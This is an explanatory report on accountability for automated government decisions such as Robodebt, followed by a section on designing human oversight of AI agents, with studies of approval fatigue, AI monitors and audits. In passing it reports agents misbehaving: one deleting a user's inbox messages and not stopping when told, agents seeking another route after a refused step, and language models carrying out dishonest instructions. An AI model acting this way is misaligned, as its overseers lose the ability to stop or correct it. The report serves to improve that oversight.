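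Agency laundering fits only parts of Robodebt. Withnell hid the method from officials who might have objected to it, which is different from using the method to avoid responsibility. DHS as an organisation came closer to laundering when it let software calculate debts, assured staff that nothing essential had changed, and left recipients unable to find out how it had worked out what they owed.

Whether a minister laundered his agency depends on why he did not know. He may have been using officials as cover if he made it clear that he did not want bad news, but not if they misled him. Monash Lens argues that ministers can routinely escape responsibility by saying "I was not advised". Devitt accepts ignorance as an excuse, except for people who prevented themselves from being informed. Australia's public service commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, holds officials to much the same standard and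 writes that "but I wasn't told" is not good enough. Since the code of conduct does not cover ministers, officials can be penalised for not asking questions that a minister can safely leave unasked.

The investigations also had different remits. The NACC looked for corrupt conduct at particular moments in 2015, 2017 and 2018. It could therefore identify people who had lied to other institutions, but these were not necessarily the people who did the most harm to recipients. An executive who sincerely defended the scheme and never checked whether it was lawful could do great damage without being corrupt.

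### When operators take the blame, or nobody does

Robodebt's front-line staff did not become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. De Brouwer acknowledged that they had properly raised concerns and that their superiors had not listened. Information Age reports that Campbell called herself a "scapegoat", but Elish's concept does not describe her position either, because she had run the department and could have asked for legal advice at any time.

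Some staff say they suffered for objecting. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports that the compliance officer Jeannie-Marie Blake is suing the government. Blake alleges that when she objected to averaging in 2016, her team leader told her to carry on, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. She says managers checked her work more closely after she gave evidence to the Royal Commission. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, her managers retaliated against her for speaking up, which differs from a moral crumple zone, where the operator takes the blame for the harm itself.

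The British subpostmasters, whom courts convicted over the errors of software they could not examine, are a much clearer example of a crumple zone than Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver of a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Vasquez had been looking away from the road, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided there was no basis for charging the company. Vasquez had a duty to watch the road, so some of the blame was fair, but Uber had designed a job in which a person had to stay alert for hours while the car almost always drove itself.

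Devitt expects armed forces to treat operators similarly. She calls them "cooked apples", good soldiers whom the military puts in situations where they can hardly make a sound decision. On her account, people deserve blame only if they understood the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a name may meet the last two conditions but not the first. Aged care assessors face a related risk of blame, because their department has stressed that its tool depends on the information they enter.

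Sometimes nobody is blamed. No single senior official was in charge of HMRC's Child Benefit checks, so there was no obvious person to ask about the missing payroll check. As of late November 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry into the Minab school strike, so the public could not tell whether the military considered anyone responsible.

### Would punishment make officials more careful?

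Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, lost $11,500 when Centrelink emptied her bank account in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. When the NACC's findings led to no charges, she was unsurprised that "no one's going to get in trouble", according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). Many victims understandably want punishment for its own sake. Some people also argue that officials would check more carefully whether a scheme was lawful if they risked their own money or careers.

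De Brouwer named Campbell and Leon because of their seniority but withheld the other ten names. His main argument against greater exposure was that fear makes people less open. The public service runs several hundred conduct investigations a year, and he thought officials who feared publicity would cooperate less and litigate more. He also thought people could learn from published examples of misconduct without knowing who was involved.

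Many public servants may never have seen these examples. According to the ANU Policy Brief, leaders of 50 agencies, with more than 45,000 employees, told their staff nothing about Robodebt in the six months after the Royal Commission reported. Penalties and lessons are unlikely to change much in offices where nobody discusses them.

Experiments give some support to both sides. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked people to perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. But they only had to explain themselves and faced no threat of a fine or dismissal. They could also find the error and act on it, unlike an aged care assessor who thinks the funding level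 is wrong.

Hospital research shows how fear can hide mistakes. Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) and found more recorded medication errors in the better-led ones. She attributed this to nurses there being more willing to report errors, not to their making more. With only eight units, other differences could have contributed. US aviation regulators act on the same idea by giving pilots limited protection from penalties if they promptly report an unintentional violation.

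Operation Myrtleford is a similar case at a much higher level. Withnell and Wilson made their most important admissions in that investigation, and prosecutors could not use that evidence against them. This protection alone may not explain their candour, because the law also compelled them to answer. Still, the public learned more about how the scheme came about, but in exchange lost the chance of a trial.

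The two sides are partly arguing about different conduct. Punishing a clerk for an honest mistake gives the next clerk a reason to hide one. But penalties for executives who hide legal advice from the Ombudsman make concealment riskier, and they need not frighten staff who report their own errors. Cases like Campbell's are harder, because a senior person failed to find out, which was not an innocent slip but, according to the NACC, was not corrupt either. A penalty for this could encourage executives to ask for legal advice, but it could also encourage them to ask only by phone, so that no record shows what they knew.

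Australia's penalties were too weak to test either theory well. An official could avoid them by retiring, and the first findings came nine years after the scheme began. If Blake's allegations are true, front-line staff who objected to the debts faced a more immediate threat than executives who continued them.

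## Designing human oversight of AI agents

Most of the systems described so far produced a single result, such as a debt, a risk score or a funding level, which a person could in principle examine before it took effect. An AI agent takes many actions in the course of a task, such as sending messages, changing records or spending money. An agent handling a benefit claim might read the file, write to an employer, compare the reply with the claimant's account and suspend the payment. Whoever oversees the agent has to decide which of these steps to review, and whether to do so before or after the agent acts.

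### How people oversee agents

People supervise agents in five main ways, and many products combine several of them:

- They approve single actions. The agent pauses, shows what it intends to do and waits for an answer. Amazon's Bedrock Agents let a person either confirm an action or take over and change its details first, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).
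- They set permissions in advance. OpenAI runs its programming agent, Codex, in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. A separate policy determines when it has to ask for more.
- They watch the agent work and interrupt it if something goes wrong.
- They check afterwards, using the agent's log or a sample of its finished work.
- They have a second AI system review what the agent wants to do and block anything that looks dangerous.

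After fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Data & Society (2026) concluded that people need to set conditions beforehand, watch during the work and audit afterwards, because each practice has its own limits.

Developers have been moving from having a person approve each action towards having an AI monitor the agent. In August 2026 Anthropic made checks by an AI the default for new sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, on several of its paid plans. The user hears about a blocked action only if the agent cannot find a safer way to continue or asks the user what to do.

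### What people do when an agent asks

Claude Code's users had been approving 97% of its requests to carry out single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these actions were probably safe, so even a careful reviewer would have approved nearly all of them. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Some rejections must have been matters of taste, but a plan is also easier to judge than a line of code.

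Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused these commands 13.6% of the time, while the AI check blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the difference, though people who click quickly also get through more requests, which could account for part of it.

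Using both checks would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the AI check alone, because the testers refused only six that the AI check allowed.

The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less. However, users are also careless with their own property. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent do everything without asking. Someone whose own files are at risk is the potential victim, so people can stop checking agents for reasons unrelated to moral distance.

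Users also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

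This is plausible, but people who distrusted the agent may have given up before reaching 750 sessions. Users also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety, most often because the agent lacks technical information or is slow. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust.

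These data mostly come from programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| How permission worked | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
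|---|---|---|
| The participant approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| An AI check allowed some actions and referred the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant set four rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked for permission, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions. The AI check referred all seven of these actions to the participants in its group, who approved 46% of them. A good monitor is therefore of limited use if the person it alerts approves the actions it flags.

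Yan added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, so the groups are not perfectly comparable. In addition, some of the approved actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight.

### Agents in government offices

US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The count covers AI in general, so it does not show how many agents make decisions about individuals.

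PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that US states are introducing agents into everyday public services. Its main example is Kansas's unemployment system, where machines now handle "auto-adjudication" and staff concentrate on cases that need human judgement. The term could describe an agent or a fixed rule, but either way the state needs a method for identifying those cases. Michigan did not treat a claimant's failure to respond as a reason for human judgement.

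The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) offers better evidence about checking, although the software involved follows coded rules and is not an AI agent. One tool handles claims from the families of veterans whose deaths were connected to their service. According to Task & Purpose, it extracts data from death certificates and application forms, applies the rules and, if it grants the claim, generates the decision. The family then receives a letter.

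*Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims* (Weston, 2026) reports that the department's inspector general found errors in about 8,000 of 8,100 such decisions. An error does not necessarily mean a wrong payment, so this figure does not show how many families lost money. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) adds that the department's quality staff agreed with the inspector general about the errors. The staff could evidently recognise the errors once someone pointed them out, which suggests that earlier checks had covered too few decisions or looked at the wrong things.

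The VA says that a trained employee makes every decision on disability claims, U.S. Medicine reports. An official told lawmakers that this employee can find evidence the software has missed (Government Executive, 2026). But *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reports that, according to VA employees, an automated claims tool makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Being able to look for missing evidence helps only if the employee suspects that something is missing and has time to search.

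Many agencies lack time for human oversight. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said staff cuts made keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He would instead give agents minimal privileges and monitor the networks they use. An adviser at US Customs and Border Protection disagreed and wanted to keep people involved. Rojas was discussing IT in general. Although network monitoring can show that an agent has opened a forbidden database, it will not show that the agent has refused a farmer's valid claim.

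The public's own use of AI may add to the workload. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases of AI causing a surge in demand for a public service. Some German social courts, for instance, largely attribute a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI.

### Five reviewers and 10,000 actions

Suppose an agency's AI agents take 10,000 consequential actions a day, and 100 of them (1%) are wrong. Five reviewers work six hours each and spend 30 seconds on each action, so they review 3,600 actions, including about 36 errors. If they catch half of those, they stop 18 errors and the other 82 go through.

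| Change | Actions reviewed | Errors stopped | Errors that go through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | 18 | 82 |
| Reviewers catch errors at the rate of Anthropic's testers | 3,600 | 5 | 95 |
| The agency employs 14 reviewers | 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Reviewers take three minutes and catch 80% | 600 | 5 | 95 |
| As above, but a check first picks out 600 actions containing 60 of the errors | 600 | 48 | 52 |

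As in the earlier model of error detection, giving reviewers more time helps only when something directs them to the actions that need checking. If reviewers in the original arrangement also wrongly stopped 2% of the correct actions they saw, they would delay about 71 people's cases while preventing 18 errors.

OpenAI has published similar figures for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. An AI reviewer considered the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user about the remaining three.

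Anyone could give three requests proper attention, but this arrangement suits programming because publishing a password or deleting a database usually looks different from ordinary work. In benefit decisions, a wrongful refusal looks exactly like a correct one, so an AI reviewer would need accurate facts about the claimant to tell them apart. If it read the same faulty record as the agent, it would probably agree with the agent's decision.

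### Power, facts and time

The failures in the earlier cases suggest seven requirements for overseeing agents. The overseer must be able to stop or change an action, a power that Australia's aged care assessors lacked and that both the EU's AI Act and Sterz and colleagues call for. An agent could draft a letter suspending someone's benefit, then wait for an official to accept, alter or discard it. If the official refuses a step, the agent should not pursue the same outcome another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another path when someone denies a request, which is helpful if a file is unavailable but not if an official has decided that a family should keep its money. The main drawback is delay, and some officials will overrule correct decisions.

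That power is of little use without reasons and facts about the person affected. Dutch officials did not know why the risk model had selected a family, and Luke Baker could not see how a robodebt had arisen. An agent's request should therefore state its effect in plain words, such as "this stops Ms Ahmed's rent money on Friday", and show the payslip or letter it is based on. In 31 of the file incidents, the approval request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its consequences.

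An official reviewing a single action may also miss a relevant fact that lies outside it, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, it is reasonable to ask a claimant for a payslip, and an agency may have good grounds to stop paying people who never reply. But if the letter went to an old address, these two steps could leave the claimant without an income, and an official who saw only the second would have no reason to object. The whole sequence takes longer to read and exposes more private information to staff. *Let the Agent Do It?* also cautions that more transparency does not always make oversight easier.

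Reviewers need enough time to judge each case, which means more than the 20 seconds per name that Israeli officers described. An agency could limit how many requests each reviewer receives and make the agents wait when the queue is full. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. In its model, referring more actions can make the system less safe because the reviewer tires. The result comes from a calculation, not an experiment on people, but the declining performance of Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

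Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents may also, over time, erode the skills that supervision requires. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice at doing the work without AI. All of this is expensive. Reviewing all 10,000 actions at three minutes each would take 84 people, so an agency with five reviewers would have to let its agents do much less or leave most actions unreviewed.

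### From a missed error to a changed rule

Australian officials could not tell senators how often delegates had challenged a funding level. Regular tests with known errors would let an agency measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment shows that planting an error is practical and can reveal a problem that a 97% approval rate neither confirms nor rules out. A government agency could run the same kind of test with fictional claimants in a copy of its records.

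Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of duties or retraining for the reviewer. They would also test agents, for example by asking for a summary of a deliberately deleted file and checking whether the agent admits it cannot provide one. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers this closely is workplace surveillance. Managers could use the measurements in performance reviews, and staff might then work towards the score.

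Robodebt recipients won appeals for years while the department kept averaging incomes, so an agency also needs a way to change a rule when an error shows that the rule is wrong. Agents could make this much easier. When a reviewer corrected an action, the agency could search its logs for every case in which an agent had followed the same instruction, then rerun those cases with a better one. Someone would need the authority to change the instruction and a deadline for deciding. The evidence for this approach comes from the scandals, not from experiments. Reopening old cases can be expensive, and a new instruction can introduce new errors.

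Training an agent on reviewers' decisions can also reinforce their mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired reviewers approve too readily, developers count those approvals as successes, and training then favours whatever tired reviewers approve. This loop is a prediction, but the Dutch risk model did learn from decisions about parents who were already under suspicion. An agency should check a sample of approvals before using them for training.

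People who report problems need the protection that "Ms Smith" did not get at Centrelink. An agency that uses AI agents could let staff report problems outside the team that runs the agents, and let a front-line worker pause one type of action while somebody investigates. Edmondson's hospital study offers modest support for making it safe to report errors. Mistaken reports would cause delays. At 10,000 actions a day, pausing everything for an hour would hold up more than 400. With fewer clerks left to object, warnings from staff who answer the telephone would matter more.

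Lastly, a named senior person should answer for the system, which nobody did for HMRC's Child Benefit checks. This person would approve what the agents may do, receive the test results and be able to switch the agents off. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026), a guide for US state and local agencies, makes "Provide Oversight and Ownership" one of its four principles. This is expert advice, and there is less evidence that naming an owner reduces errors than there is for the other requirements. An owner without a budget or authority could become a moral crumple zone. An owner who fears blame might keep a system switched off even if it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it would replace.

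### Restricting the agent or the reviewer

Giving operators fewer choices can make the outcome safer but leave them feeling less responsible for it, as in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues. An agency can avoid much of this conflict by restricting the agent rather than the reviewer. If an agent can propose a suspension but has no technical means of carrying it out, its worst mistakes do less damage, and the official still has a real decision to make.

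The conflict remains because reviewers may be careless or prejudiced. If they introduce more errors than they correct, claimants would on average do better without them. In that case the agency should remove the review and hold the person who set the agent's limits responsible for the results. Keeping an official to sign the decisions would only make it harder to see who had made them.

How managers write those limits matters too. In die-roll experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people who gave a machine a goal were far less honest than people who wrote rules for it. A manager who tells agents to recover £350 million does not have to think about how they will do it, whereas writing "stop the payment if the claimant has not replied within a month" requires the manager to at least picture a claimant who does not reply. Writing rules is only a partial safeguard, since some of the people who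 wrote them in the experiments cheated too.

### How agents differ from officials

The cases in this history involved people and fairly simple software, and agents have some advantages over both. An agency can log every step an agent takes. It can also rerun a case with one fact changed, such as the claimant's nationality, and see whether the decision changes. This test would not have been reliable with a Dutch official, who would have remembered the file.

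However, agents do not always give the same answer twice. Yan had a language model classify 20 software tools ten times each by what they could do. The model labeled each of the ten clear cases consistently, but it gave five of the ten difficult ones different action labels on different runs. Investigators would most want to rerun the difficult cases, so a single rerun may not settle what went wrong.

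The agency also needs a pause control that works whatever the agent does, such as withdrawing the agent's access to the payment system. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Agents can flag problems themselves. Anthropic reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask its user a question more often than the user interrupts it. It mostly asks how to do the job, for example which approach the user prefers, whereas Colleen Taylor objected that the job itself was wrong. Köbis and colleagues found that language models carried out dishonest instructions much more often than people did. Newer models may refuse more often, but an agency should not count on an agent to object as Taylor did.

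Agents also work faster than officials, and one can send thousands of letters before anyone reads the first reply. A hundred copies of one agent are likely to misunderstand a rule in the same way, whereas a hundred officials would probably misunderstand it in different ways. Repeating the same mistake does more damage but leaves a clearer pattern for an auditor to find.

The published data on agents may be a poor guide to government work. Almost half of the agent actions that Anthropic studied were in software engineering, where a mistake often harms the user, who can see it when the program fails. An official who uses an agent to process claims may never meet the claimant or learn what happened to her. Programmers supervise agents loosely even when they bear the consequences, and officials without that incentive are unlikely to do better unless their agency builds it into their jobs.

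### Approving actions or setting limits

Many developers now want people to spend less time approving individual decisions and more time writing rules, auditing finished work and limiting what agents can do. An example shows how this could prevent more errors. Suppose that 60 of the agency's 100 daily errors come from one bad instruction, which affects 200 claims a day. Auditors who looked closely at 50 of those claims would find about 15 errors, enough to show that something was wrong with the instruction. Correcting it would prevent 60 errors a day, more than three times as many as the five reviewers stop. Auditors can also notice the kind of unequal treatment that Dutch officials could not see from single files.

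A random sample of 50 of the 10,000 actions would include, on average, only one of the affected claims. The auditors would do better to sample each type of case separately, starting with the types that produce complaints.

Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety systems had flagged. It found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI check. Users chose which mode to work in and another model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers.

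Agencies have good reasons to keep some single approvals. An audit finds an error only after the error has harmed someone, and in the example above, an agency that audited every five working days could let 300 wrong decisions through before an audit found them. Yan's participants were also worse at blocking unwanted actions when they set rules beforehand. Professional rule-writers might do better, but they failed in Robodebt, while compliance officers working on individual cases saw the mistake. If an agency moves all its staff from cases to rules, it may lose the people most likely to discover that a rule is bad.

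Even people who like unattended agents keep human review for some work. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automatic checks for all his own coding but goes back to reviewing each step when the agent's work affects other teams. This is only one engineer's practice, and he may have to face the colleagues affected, a pressure that claimants cannot put on an official.

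An agency could reserve individual approval for actions it cannot undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it studied were irreversible. At that rate, 80 of the 10,000 daily actions would need approval, and the five reviewers could spend over 22 minutes on each. Government work would probably produce a higher share, but even at 5% the reviewers would have more than three and a half minutes per action.

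An official can restore a suspended benefit in the database with a few clicks, but that does not help a family that has already missed a rent payment. To decide which actions count as irreversible and need approval, the agency should therefore examine what happened to people after past mistakes, including how long they waited for their money.
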